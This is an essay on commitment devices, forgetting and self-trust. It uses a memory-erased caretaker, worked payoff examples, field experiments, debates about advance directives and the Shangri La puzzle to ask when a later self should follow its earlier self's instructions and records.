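Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, list devices that run from flushing cigarettes down the toilet, through a public announcement, to a private promise that one is unwilling to break. A physical constraint needs nothing from the later self. The smoker has no cigarettes in the house whether or not he remembers throwing them away, and the ropes would have held Ulysses even if he had forgotten who tied them. (His crew did have to remember their orders.)

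A penalty works only if the later self takes it into account. She need not remember agreeing to it, since she can learn of it from a notice on the kitchen table. But a penalty she has never heard of cannot influence her, even though it will still apply to her.

Erasing an agent's memory destroys her resolutions unless a record or a habit preserves them. Even if she reads a record of a resolution, she won't recall making it, and nothing forces her to respect it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou considers whether a rational agent can be resolute, meaning willing to stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. If she can, setting up locks and penalties may be "a needlessly roundabout route". That argument is less persuasive for a forgetful agent, who may not know what she resolved.

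Precommitment is also difficult to time. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations, highly impulsive agents would not precommit just before a temptation, but their preference for precommitment rose steeply as the delay before the temptation grew. An agent whose memory is regularly erased has to weigh the advantage of committing early against the risk of forgetting, because a longer delay means more erasures between setting the commitment device and encountering it.

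### The price of a lock and the price of a penalty

Suppose the boiler needs descaling on Tuesday. The job takes the caretaker 6 units of effort that day and saves her 8 later. On Monday both amounts lie in the future, so her present bias reduces them by the same factor. Leaving out that factor, here and below, she values the job at 8 − 6 = 2. On Tuesday she multiplies only the later benefit by 0.7, which makes it 5.6, less than the 6 units of effort, so she refuses. One time in ten, she wakes on Tuesday with a fever, and the job would take 15 units of effort.

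On Monday she can do nothing, or she can leave a deposit of 1 with a neighbour, who keeps it if the boiler is not clean by Tuesday night. She can also fit a time lock that holds her in the boiler room until she has finished. The outcomes, valued from Monday's point of view, are these:

| Device | Ordinary day (9 in 10) | Fever (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses: 0 | Refuses: 0 | 0 |
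| Penalty of 1, known | Does the job: 2 | Pays: −1 | 1.7 |
| Hard lock | Does the job: 2 | Does the job: −7 | 1.1 |
| Penalty of 1, forgotten | Refuses and pays: −1 | Refuses and pays: −1 | −1 |

Without a device, she never does the job. If she knows about the penalty, then on an ordinary day she works, because working loses her 0.4 (5.6 − 6) and refusing loses her 1. With a fever, working would lose her 9.4, so she pays the neighbour instead. Her average gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. The lock makes her work on ordinary days and through the fever, when the benefit is 8 and the burden is 15, so her average gain is only 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 7 = 1.1. If she has forgotten the penalty, she never works and loses the deposit every time.

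According to Strotz, people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

A penalty below 0.4 is worse than none, because she will pay it every time. A penalty between 0.4 and 9.4 has the intended effect, and within that range a smaller one is better because she sometimes has to pay it. Above 9.4, the penalty acts as a lock, because she works even with a fever.

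The choice between the two devices depends on the probability q that Tuesday's caretaker will learn of the penalty. The penalty is worth 1.7q − (1 − q), or 2.7q − 1. It is better than nothing when q is above 0.37, but better than the lock only when q is above 0.78. A caretaker who often misplaces her notebook is better off with the lock, despite the fevers.

But she may not need the notebook. If Tuesday's caretaker thinks it more than 40% likely that a penalty of 1 is in force, the expected loss from refusing exceeds 0.4, and she does the job on an ordinary day. If she habitually leaves a deposit with the neighbour, she can guess that she has probably done so again.

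### A constraint without its reason

Unlike the lock in the table, most locks can be forced. Suppose Tuesday's caretaker could force hers, with an effort as bad for her as a penalty of 1. On an ordinary day she would rather do the job, and with a fever she would force the lock. The average is again 1.7, the same as for the known penalty, but this time she cannot overlook the device because it is on the door. A visible obstacle that is tiresome to remove therefore suits a forgetful agent well. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, gives the mild example of smokers who carry no cigarettes and so have to beg them from other people.

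Some constraints protect against a danger that the later self knows nothing about. Suppose the caretaker finds a padlock on the storeroom and has a pair of bolt cutters. She can see no reason for the padlock, and opening the door would save her a walk to the village, a benefit of 1. But someone, probably she herself, took the trouble to fit it. If the danger behind the door would do her a harm of 50, she should leave the padlock alone unless she puts the chance of danger below 2%. G. K. Chesterton similarly advised that nobody should clear away a fence across a road before finding out why it is there.

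Repeated erasure makes such constraints fragile, even if each self is careful. An agent with a continuous memory can decide once whether to leave the padlock on, but the caretaker must decide again every morning. Once one self cuts it off, it no longer binds the later ones. If each self has a 5% chance of removing it, the padlock has about a 21% chance of lasting thirty days.

A note explaining the padlock helps a great deal. "Smelled gas on Monday, engineer coming Thursday" gives her a reason to leave the padlock alone on Tuesday and to remove it on Friday. Without the note, she may open the door too early or keep it shut for years.

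The same kind of note would do little to get the boiler descaled. Tuesday's caretaker could read that descaling costs 6 and saves 8, agree with both figures, and still refuse because she weighs them differently. She needs to read instead that the neighbour is holding her deposit.

A note could also list exceptions. If the lock opened only when she had a fever, its value would rise from 1.1 to 1.8. But on an ordinary day she would have a motive to decide that she felt feverish, so somebody else would have to keep the key and take her temperature. Schelling saw the same difficulty in all kinds of commitments. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is terminally ill, and any procedure that releases him must not also release everyone who merely wants a cigarette. Schelling also imagines an inspection of people who have contracted to be confined until they have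 gone thirty days without smoking, to find out why they are screaming.

### Why a reminder can leave the agent worse off

*On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) shows that better memory does not always help, even though forgetting a penalty is so harmful. In its model, a person has one task, which is a burden on the day she does it and benefits her afterwards. Each time she puts it off, there is a fixed probability that she will still remember it the next day, and once she forgets it she never recalls it. She may also be present-biased. Ericson calls her naive if she expects to have no present bias in future, and sophisticated if she predicts it correctly.

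Suppose descaling still costs 6 but now saves 10, and there are no fevers. With a factor of 0.7, doing it today is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the caretaker would rather do it today than never. She would prefer to do it tomorrow, which is worth 0.7 × (10 − 6) = 2.8 from today's point of view. If she is naive, she is sure that she will do it tomorrow unless she forgets. But if she thinks she has only a 30% chance of remembering, waiting is worth 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, so she does the job today.

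If she knows she has a reminder system that raises her daily chance of remembering to 90%, waiting is worth 2.52, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. Without a deadline, she never does the job. With a deadline five days away, she does it on the last day if she still remembers, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without the reminders she was certain to finish, because the risk of forgetting gave her a reason to act at once.

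A sophisticated caretaker has a similar problem. In one of Ericson's equilibria, she does the job each day with the probability that makes waiting as attractive as acting. Better memory makes waiting safer, so this probability has to fall. With these payoffs and no deadline, Ericson's formulas imply that if she remembers half the time, she has a 56% chance of acting each day and the opportunity is worth 2.86 to her, measured without present bias. If she remembers nine times in ten, the chance falls to 6% and the value to 1.59. She might therefore turn down a free reminder, because forgetting commits her to acting now, much as it committed the investment bot to honesty towards Alice.

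The harm comes from expecting the reminder. A surprise reminder cannot have encouraged her to wait, and Ericson proves that it never reduces welfare in the model. Better memory also helps when the task is harder on some days than others, since she can wait for an easy day. A person without present bias always gains from this, but a present-biased person gains only if the benefit of waiting outweighs the harm from extra delay. In the published version, Ericson adds that expected reminders can lower the probability of completing the task as well as welfare.

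The best time for a surprise reminder also depends on present bias. Ericson simulates a task with a deadline in period 15 and a 90% chance of remembering it from one period to the next. For someone without present bias, a reminder is most useful in period 4, because a person who has not acted by then has probably forgotten. For a naive procrastinator with a present-bias factor of 0.8, it is most useful in the last period, because after an earlier reminder she would put the task off and might forget it again.

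A caretaker with no notebook is the extreme case of Ericson's model where the chance of remembering is zero. If she knows she will forget, she will do today any job that she would rather do today than never. A notebook removes that pressure. Each self can read "descale the boiler" and leave it for tomorrow, without remembering that every earlier self did the same. It would help if she also recorded each postponement, since a list of twenty would give even a naive self some evidence about what she will do tomorrow.

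She may not write anything down. Writing takes effort now for a later benefit, so people can procrastinate over it like any other task. In Ericson's model, when the effort required falls within a certain range, a naive person always plans to write the note tomorrow and never does. Andreou makes a similar point about commitment devices in general, which can be so hard to find that a procrastinator who sincerely wants one may put off looking.

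### What happens when people are offered commitment devices?

Field experiments show that some people want to bind themselves and that doing so can change their behavior. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered clients of a Philippine bank an account that stayed locked until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 28% opened one. After a year, savings among everyone offered the account had grown by about 80% relative to the control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Philippine smokers a contract under which they would lose a deposit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed, but smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not. In experiments of this kind, usually between 10% and 30% of people accept the offer.

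People who sign commitment contracts do not always benefit. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income savers an account with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. The average effect on savings was large, yet 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they chose penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems. Similarly, a penalty of 0.3 in the boiler example would be too weak, so the caretaker would incur it every time and never do the job.

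The people who sign commitment contracts may also not be the ones who need them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts to go to the gym more often. Many accepted, and they exercised significantly more. But about half of those who accepted also took up a contract to go to the gym less often, and hardly anyone could need both. When the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. They estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy for each visit would have produced the same average change more efficiently.

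Commitment devices may work partly by aiding memory. The research centre J-PAL (2021) notes that commitment accounts may help by reminding people to save, in which case a simple reminder might work as well without restricting anyone. Ericson cites an experiment in which randomly assigned reminders increased savings, with a larger effect on present-biased people. Forgetting can also look like procrastination, because both leave the task undone at the deadline, and Ericson warns that researchers who assume perfect memory will misjudge how present-biased people are.

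The participants in these trials could generally remember signing, so the trials cannot show how the devices would work after an erasure. A bank would still refuse the withdrawal, but the smokers' deposit would deter only someone who knew about it. *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the research, calls for more work on "soft" commitments, whose only penalties are psychological. Erasure threatens these most, because a person who doesn't know she made a promise won't feel ashamed of breaking it.

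### By what right does an earlier self bind a later one?

The boiler example is judged only by what Monday's caretaker wants, and Tuesday's might object to that. Strotz raised this problem when he asked at which date a person should be sovereign. He concluded that the economist's rule of respecting the consumer's own choice has no meaning here, because the consumer makes different choices at different dates.

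Schelling approaches the question through Captain Ahab, who begs his shipmates not to burn the stump of his leg, although the wound will kill him if they don't. Schelling at first found this an easy case, since Ahab would thank them afterwards. But the Ahab who thanks them is no longer in pain, and he might withdraw his thanks if he learned that his other leg needed burning too. Schelling decides that he has no neutral way to weigh an hour of agony against the years that follow, and that he is taking sides when he favours the Ahab who wants to live. When both selves are authentic, he argues, the question is how to be fair to two parties with opposite needs.

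As Schelling describes it, American law mostly declines to enforce one self's wishes against another's. It enforces promises to other people but not vows to oneself, so a health farm cannot hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he begged the staff the day before to refuse. Schelling regards this as a gap in the law but is wary of filling it. He worries that the "wrong" self might act first and bind the better one, and that employers, judges and spouses might demand "voluntary" vows as a condition of their help.

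Psychiatric self-binding directives are the nearest medical equivalent of Ulysses's order. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, may instruct her doctors while she is well to treat her during a future episode of mania, even if she refuses treatment then. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analysed such arrangements in 1982. Schelling, drawing on her analysis, warns that what seems best for these patients may conflict with much broader constitutional principles, because the directive authorises confinement. A strong argument for the directive is that the patient usually recovers and can then judge whether the treatment was right, and renew or cancel the directive before the next episode.

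A person with advanced dementia will not recover and may not remember signing an advance directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of the earlier self. He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and supposes that years before she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view about her critical ones. In Dworkin's view, respect for autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her life by her own values. Since Margo has lost that ability, he concludes that her last competent decision stands and that doctors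 who treat her against it violate her autonomy, however contented she is.

Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not live by the kind of overall plan that critical interests require. Those who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and nobody is required to inform them the way a doctor must inform a patient before an operation. Margo cannot revise her directive, as a competent patient could if her situation turned out better than she feared. Someone with so little psychological connection to the signer may also not be the person whom the directive was meant to govern. Dresser would give priority to the patient's current interests.

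In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on the case of a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She had asked in writing for euthanasia if dementia ever forced her into a nursing home, although part of the document suggested that she would choose the moment herself. When she entered one, she could no longer make a coherent request. She sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was too soon. Her doctor put a sedative in her coffee before giving the lethal drugs, and when the woman began to rise, her family held her down. Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court in The Hague cleared her. The Supreme Court upheld that result, ruling that a doctor may act on an earlier written request when the patient can no longer express her will. But the doctor must also be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably, and must consider whether her present behaviour is inconsistent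 with the request. The ruling therefore does not go as far as Dworkin, because it would not allow a doctor to end the life of a patient as contented as Margo, whatever she had written.

Unlike either patient, the caretaker loses her memory but keeps her judgement. Every self is therefore competent, which removes Dworkin's reason for preferring the earlier one. Dresser's worry about ignorance still applies, because Monday's caretaker cannot know about Tuesday's fever. And no later self will remember the episode well enough to thank the earlier self or complain.

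Monday's caretaker does have one good argument, at least where the conflict is due to present bias. Each self wants all the others to do a job that costs 6 and saves 8, and makes an exception only for her own day. Tuesday's self, for example, would agree that Wednesday's should do it. Schelling wonders how many later selves must endorse an early decision to make a quorum, and here every self supports it except the one whose turn it is to work. Their support does not depend on remembering an agreement. It is missing if Friday's caretaker simply cares less about a guest than Monday's did, and it gives Monday's no authority over matters that only the later self can judge, such as whether she is ill. Strotz similarly suggested trusting a person to divide spending and saving over the rest of his life, provided that the plan did not start for a couple of years.

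## When should a later self carry out instructions it does not remember giving?

Agents use locks and penalties to constrain later selves who may disagree with them, but a plain instruction leaves the later self free. Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who discovers this after sincerely swearing off gambling. When he next has the chance to play, he finds that his resolution is now only a memory of an idea and a feeling, and he sees with anguish that "nothing prevents me from gambling". Ferrero (2006) retells the story in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* and points out that the gambler isn't weak-willed. Every past resolution has the same problem, because someone who can bind himself just by deciding can release himself in the same way.

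The caretaker seems to be in an even weaker position than the gambler. He remembers making his resolution and why he made it, while she has only a line of her own handwriting. But she also has a reason to obey that he lacks, because Monday's caretaker may have known something that Tuesday's cannot recover. The gambler knows everything his earlier self knew, so he loses nothing by thinking the matter through again. If the notebook is genuine and she wrote it honestly, Tuesday's caretaker can treat its instructions as decisions she has delegated to someone better informed.

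### What delegation is worth

Suppose the caretaker has to choose which of two valves to leave open. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Monday's caretaker spent the afternoon tracing the pipes before writing her note, and decisions she makes this carefully are right 90% of the time. Tuesday's caretaker could decide afresh with an 80% chance of being right, but the effort takes 0.5 off the value, so a fresh decision is worth 7.5. Following the note is worth 9 if nothing relevant has changed overnight, and 5 if something has, because the note is then right only half the time. She should follow it as long as the chance of such a change is below 37.5%. If Monday's caretaker was tired and had only a 70% chance of being right, Tuesday's should decide afresh even if nothing has changed.

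Part of the gain is saved effort, and people seem to value this even when they have forgotten nothing. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) asked subjects to buy or decline a series of assets. The subjects could always see all the relevant information, and switching cost them nothing, yet they relied on their earlier choices. Khaw and Zorrilla conclude that the subjects did this to save thought.

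The calculation leaves out the other selves. Leaving the left valve open may be half of a plan that Wednesday's caretaker will complete, and Tuesday's caretaker could ruin that plan by acting on a better idea. The calculation also assumes that both selves want the same thing, but the two who disagreed over the guest's wine did not.

### Trusting the self who decided

Hinchman's *Trust and Will* argues that people who act on an intention without reconsidering it are trusting the self who formed it. They don't need proof that this self was reliable, and they should follow through unless they have good evidence that it was untrustworthy or good reason to believe that circumstances have changed. Someone who checks her own track record before each act treats her earlier self as a stranger, which Hinchman calls self-alienation. This may be appropriate when the stakes are high or the skill is new,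 but nobody could live that way all the time.

Hinchman uses three voters to illustrate how trust in an earlier self can fail. Each arrives at the polls intending to vote for the same candidate. Ally overhears how the candidate's policies will hurt her personally and votes for the rival, though she still believes she should vote as planned. In doing so she betrays her trust in her earlier self, and she regrets it. Amy overhears new considerations, checks them on her phone and changes her mind, which disappoints that trust but does not betray it. Annie hears someone describe outgrowing a party loyalty much like the one she was raised in. She can find no mistake in her reasoning, but she begins to wonder whether she stopped reasoning too soon, and she fears that sticking to her plan would betray her trust in her earlier self.

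The caretaker can recognise Amy's situation, since a new puddle on the floor is a new consideration. Annie's situation is harder for her to recognise, because she doesn't know whether Monday's self thought for an afternoon or a minute. She also can't rely on a lack of contrary evidence as much as Hinchman's voters can. A person who made a decision while drunk usually remembers having been drunk, and so knows to distrust the decision, but an erasure removes that memory too. Hinchman's rule is therefore safe for the caretaker only where bad decisions leave visible traces, or where she habitually records what state she was in.

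It also matters whom she was writing to. In *On the Risks of Resting Assured* (Hinchman, 2017), a lost hiker reads the lips of a wilderness guide who despises him as she mutters that the campsite lies to the north. He can use this as evidence. If she turns and tells him the same thing, she invites his trust and takes on an obligation to him. Similarly, "keep out of the storeroom" on a page headed "For tomorrow" is a message to Tuesday's caretaker. The same words among Monday's jottings may have been Monday's caretaker reminding herself to stay out while the paint dried.

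An agent can also benefit from writing an instruction that its successor has no reason to follow. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. You can't form the intention, because you know that the next day you will have no reason to drink. A forgetful agent could come close to forming it by leaving a note that says "drink this" for a trusting successor, although Kavka's rules forbid winning through ignorance. The successor would then drink the toxin and become ill, even though drinking it has no effect on the payment.

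Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning, explained the puzzle in terms of regret. To form an intention, you must expect that you won't later regret carrying it out, and that you would regret not doing so. The caretaker fails this test almost every time, since she will forget by morning what she did today. But Hinchman argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* that the test should be whether you would regret having trusted the intention if you looked back from a standpoint that still makes sense of it, not whether you expect to regret it. For example, someone about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents can still resolve to spend a loving week with them first, although she expects to regret it. Nobody has to occupy the standpoint in Hinchman's test, so it works for an agent with no memory. Monday's caretaker can ask whether a self who knew the whole story would regret trusting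 her note.

### Is the earlier self a different agent?

Ferrero considers a philosopher who wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk, hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill it, or simply decide to do it. If she simply decides, she will spill the ink because it is still worth spilling. In Ferrero's view, she can rely on her memory of having thought the matter through because the reasons for her decision are stable. The caretaker, however, can't tell whether reasons she has forgotten still hold. If she has forgotten why she should stay out of a room, she can't tell whether to avoid it for a day because of wet paint or for years because of rotten floorboards.

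In a later paper, Ferrero describes such decisions as a division of deliberative labour and gives two main conditions for not reopening a question. The agent must be in no better position to decide now than when she first decided, and she must reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again in equally good conditions. The caretaker can usually assume she meets the second condition because she keeps her goals and habits of reasoning. To judge whether she meets the first, she needs to know how well placed she was to decide on Monday.

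In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) asks what governing oneself over time requires beyond governing oneself at each moment. Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully but doesn't govern himself, because the ropes keep him from governing his actions while the Sirens sing. An agent who governs herself over time is in charge at each moment, and her plans also link what she does at different times. Bratman compares this to people acting together, each of whom intends to do their part in a way that fits with the others' parts. Like Schelling, he doesn't think the earlier and later selves can bargain with each other. The later self also can't influence the earlier one, although the earlier self can anticipate what the later one will do.

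By this standard, a caretaker who reads a note, accepts it and fits her day around it is closer to governing herself than Ulysses was. But Bratman's links normally depend on an intention that persists and is updated, while the caretaker's intention disappears overnight, so she has to form a new one. His rule against dropping intentions covers only a person who has confidently regarded her grounds as adequate the whole time. Tuesday's caretaker has not done that, so she doesn't break the rule if she drops Monday's plan.

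Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, think philosophers have invented the problem of how you can act freely on a decision your earlier self made. If you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and buy one at noon, they say, you made that decision yourself. Only someone who treats the two selves as different agents could see manipulation here, and if they really were different agents, the first could not form an intention for the second at all. Ferrero's conditions are also too strict for ordinary life, since at noon you are probably better placed to know what you would enjoy than you were at breakfast, and yet nothing is wrong with buying the burrito.

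Nefsky and Tenenbaum also reject Sarah Paul's argument that breaking a decision harms you indirectly by giving you evidence that your decisions don't settle what you do. They object that you would then be eating the burrito partly to protect your willpower. Paul's argument has a further weakness in the caretaker's case, because if Tuesday's self ignores a note without leaving a trace, Wednesday's self never learns of it and has no new reason to doubt the notebook.

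The one-agent answer works for the burrito because the intention survives from breakfast to noon and causes the action directly. Nefsky and Tenenbaum concede that the case is different when someone decides to take up Tai Chi, is immediately knocked out by a baseball, and wakes with neither the intention to sign up nor any memory of the decision. If he later remembers that he made the decision, but not why, and signs up on that basis alone, he is treating it like an expert's advice. The caretaker is in this position every morning, except that she reads about the decision instead of remembering it. So even if both selves are one agent, she still has to decide whether to take the advice, and being the same person helps mainly as evidence that her earlier self shared her aims.

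The disagreement between Bratman and his critics matters in practice when two options are equally good. Another of Sartre's characters must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Bratman thinks this man governs himself less fully if he chooses one and then switches without a better reason. Nefsky and Tenenbaum compare him to a shopper wavering between a red and a blue shirt, who is indecisive but still acts from a single point of view. Suppose the caretaker has to dig a drain and could run it equally well along the north or the south wall. She loses nothing by changing her mind before she starts. Once she has dug a metre of trench along the north wall, the routes are no longer equal, and a later self who ignores that trench may leave two half-dug drains.

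### What an old action reveals

A trench saves her work, and it is also evidence that digging was worthwhile, because someone with her goals chose to do it. In *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) studied a person or firm that remembers its earlier actions but not the reasons for them. They found that in a stable environment, this amnesia makes the agent more likely to stick to its old policy than it would be with full recall ("inertia"). In a volatile environment, amnesia can make the agent less likely to stick to it ("impulsiveness"). *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (2022) explains this difference by the fact that a past action reveals less about the present the more the environment changes.

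In this example, one loss of memory has both effects. The house has two wells, one cleaner than the other, and a test that identifies the cleaner one 70% of the time. On Monday the caretaker runs the test three times and uses the well it picks most often. On Tuesday she runs it once more, and it picks the other well.

If Monday's chosen well won all three tests, it had a 92.7% chance of being the cleaner one. If it won two, the chance was 70%. If she remembers only which well she used, averaging over the two possibilities gives 78.4%. She then allows for the chance that the wells changed places overnight. Since Tuesday's test is right 70% of the time, she should switch if her remaining confidence in Monday's choice is below 70%.

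| Chance of an overnight change | Remembers three wins | Remembers two wins | Has forgotten the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88%: keep | 68%: switch | 76%: keep |
| 20% | 76%: keep | 62%: switch | 67%: switch |

When changes are rare, a caretaker with a full memory would switch on 27% of Tuesdays, and one who has forgotten the score would never switch. When changes are common, the first would switch on 28% of Tuesdays and the second on 43%. In both cases the forgetful caretaker responds correctly to what she knows. Forgetting only slightly lowers her chance of using the cleaner well, from 76.8% to 75.6% when changes are rare and from 72.1% to 70% when they are common. She could avoid this loss by writing down the score.

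How long a habit has lasted also matters. According to *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, which applies the same idea to firms, a manager who inherits a policy without its rationale generally has good reason to be more reluctant to change it if the environment is stable and the firm has followed the policy for long enough. A recently adopted policy is weaker evidence.

That firm kept its memory while it followed the policy, so it could have changed course as contrary evidence built up. The caretaker loses hers every night, so forty days at the same well may be much weaker evidence than they seem. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each receives a private signal and sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Ann adopts, so Bob infers that her signal was favourable, and because his is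 too, he adopts. Carol then adopts even if her own signal is unfavourable, because the two choices before her outweigh it. Everyone after Carol does the same, and none of their choices adds any information. If the caretaker's notebook lists only which well she used, her third self may already be in Carol's position, and the next thirty-seven entries may only repeat the earlier choice. If she recorded test results instead, the evidence would accumulate.

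### Sunk costs as a substitute for memory

The caretaker may also find out what an earlier self spent. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) argue that a forgetful agent should consider sunk costs (money or effort that can't be recovered), which economists usually advise ignoring. Suppose the caretaker has forgotten how much she expected a roof repair to be worth, but has the receipt for the scaffolding. If the scaffolding was expensive, she must have expected a lot from the repair, or she would not have started it. She should therefore be more willing to finish it. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after they knew it would lose money.

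A high initial cost can also be a bad sign. If the scaffolding was expensive because the roof is in a terrible state, the rest of the job may be expensive too. Baliga and Ely call the resulting reluctance the pro-rata effect, and in their model either effect can be stronger. They prove that neither self has a reason to depart from the best plan, so the driver's difficulty does not arise here.

They tested the idea on 100 MBA students, each of whom considered 20 projects. A project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with each possibility equally likely. The students first decided which of the 20 to start, then went back to decide which to finish. By then they could see what they had paid to start each project but had to remember its value, unless the screen showed that only one value was possible.

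A project worth 7 that costs 6 to start can at best break even, because finishing costs at least 1. A student who has paid 6 can therefore infer that the project is worth 12, and should pay 10 to finish it. A student who has paid 1 can infer nothing, since starting was sensible either way. The project is then worth 9.5 on average, and paying 10 would be a mistake. The students finished the following shares of projects when finishing cost 10:

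| | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 12 | 90% | 58% |
| Value forgotten, 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

When the students knew the value was 12, they should have finished every project, but they finished fewer of those with a high starting cost, which is the pro-rata effect. When they had to rely on memory, they finished more of the projects with a high starting cost (43%) than of those with a low one (34%). Baliga and Ely emphasise the swing of 41 percentage points between the two conditions, which is highly significant. But the difference in the memory condition is not significant by itself, so the swing could mostly reflect the disappearance of the pro-rata effect. Better evidence comes from the students who had always finished projects they knew to be worth 12. In the memory condition, they finished 32% of the projects that had cost 1 to start and 50% of those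 that had cost 6, a difference of borderline significance.

Even these students used the clue much less than they could have. Perhaps they missed it or doubted themselves. Paying 10 to finish is worthwhile only if more than 60% of the projects a student started at a cost of 6 were worth 12. A student who suspected that she had started many of them carelessly was right to stop, because a past action is good evidence only if the past self had good reasons for it.

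### What to put in an instruction

Monday's caretaker can spare her successor most of this guesswork. She might write: "Tomorrow, use the left well. It won all three tests today. If it rains hard overnight, test twice, and switch to the right well if it wins both tests. I took my time over this and felt well."

The first sentence gives the act and the day it is for, so a successor who reads it in March will know whether it still applies. Because the second gives the reason, a successor who finds a dead rat in the left well will know that the tests could not have allowed for it, and she can overrule the note without fearing that Monday's self knew something more.

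The third sentence gives the conditions for dropping the instruction. Monday's caretaker should set them because she knows what her decision depended on. If hard rain has a 20% chance of reversing which well is better, one contrary test is not enough to outweigh three earlier tests in the chosen well's favor, but two are. A successor who knew only which well to use would switch after one contrary test.

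Together, the last sentence and the score show how confident the author was and whether that confidence was justified, which is the evidence Annie lacked about her own reasoning. They also help the reader decide when to resist an instruction. Writing "I was in a hurry, check this if you can" makes an instruction easier to overrule, and a careful author should want that if she really was in a hurry.

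All of this takes time to write, and much of it will make little difference. At the wells, the score made a difference of only one or two percentage points. If she has time to add only one thing to a bare instruction, it should usually be the reason, because the reader can often tell from it when the instruction has expired, as with the padlock.

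## What should a later self believe when it reads its own records?

The note about the wells is useful only if Tuesday's caretaker believes it, and so far she has had no reason to doubt her notebook. But suppose someone could have altered the notebook, and the pages would look the same either way. Philosophers have studied the same problem in the case of a traveller who has to doubt her own memory rather than a notebook.

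### Two roads to Shangri La

In 2003, Frank Arntzenius told the story of a traveller to Shangri La, whose guardians admit only people who, once inside, no longer know which road they took. The guardians toss a fair coin to choose her road, heads for the mountains and tails for the sea. They leave her memory alone if she goes by the mountains, but if she goes by the sea, they replace her memories of it with memories of the mountains as she enters. She knows all this before she sets out.

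The coin lands heads, so she travels by the mountains. She can see them on the way, so she is certain of her route, and nobody interferes with her memory. Yet Arntzenius argues that once she is inside, her confidence that she came by the mountains should drop to 1/2. She would have the same memories if she had come by the sea, so they are not evidence for either route, and she can rely only on the odds of the coin toss.

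This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's mind. Let Cr(A) be a person's credence in A, her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Cr(A | E) be her credence in A on the supposition that E is true, which equals Cr(A and E)/Cr(E). Under the rule, when she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in A should equal her old Cr(A | E). If she is certain of A, then Cr(A and E) equals Cr(E) for any E, so her credence in A should stay at 1 whatever she learns, but the traveller's falls from 1 to 1/2.

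It also conflicts with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If Cr₀ is her credence now and Cr₁ her credence later, the principle is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Under the reflection principle, an agent should treat her future self as an expert. If she is sure that tomorrow she will give rain a 70% chance, she should give it 70% today. This principle gives the wrong answer for the traveller on the mountain road. She is sure that tonight she will give only a 50% chance to having come through the mountains, so under the principle she should give it 50% now, even though she is looking at them.

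Philosophers have defended both principles with Dutch strategies, and the traveller seems open to one. On the mountain road she will pay 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if she came by the mountains. Inside, she will sell it back for 0.60. If the coin sends her by the sea, the bookmaker sells her a sea ticket and buys it back at the same prices, so she loses 0.30 on either road. Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that van Fraassen used an argument of this type to defend reflection, and that some critics replied that since reflection is implausible, all such arguments must be flawed.

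### Should the mountain traveller stay certain?

Others think Arntzenius is wrong about the traveller. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a rational agent keeps a belief that was once well supported, even if its present evidence no longer supports it. On this view, you should leave a belief unchanged when you learn something that, beforehand, you had good reason to think had no bearing on it. If you knew in advance exactly what you would experience, experiencing it should change nothing. The traveller knew that she would end up with mountain memories on either road, so having them gives her no reason to give up her certainty. Schwarz adds that an agent who gives up such a belief foreseeably moves away from the truth and exposes itself to a sure loss. (The ticket prices above come from his example of someone who builds a duplicate of herself and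 then becomes unsure which of the two she is.)

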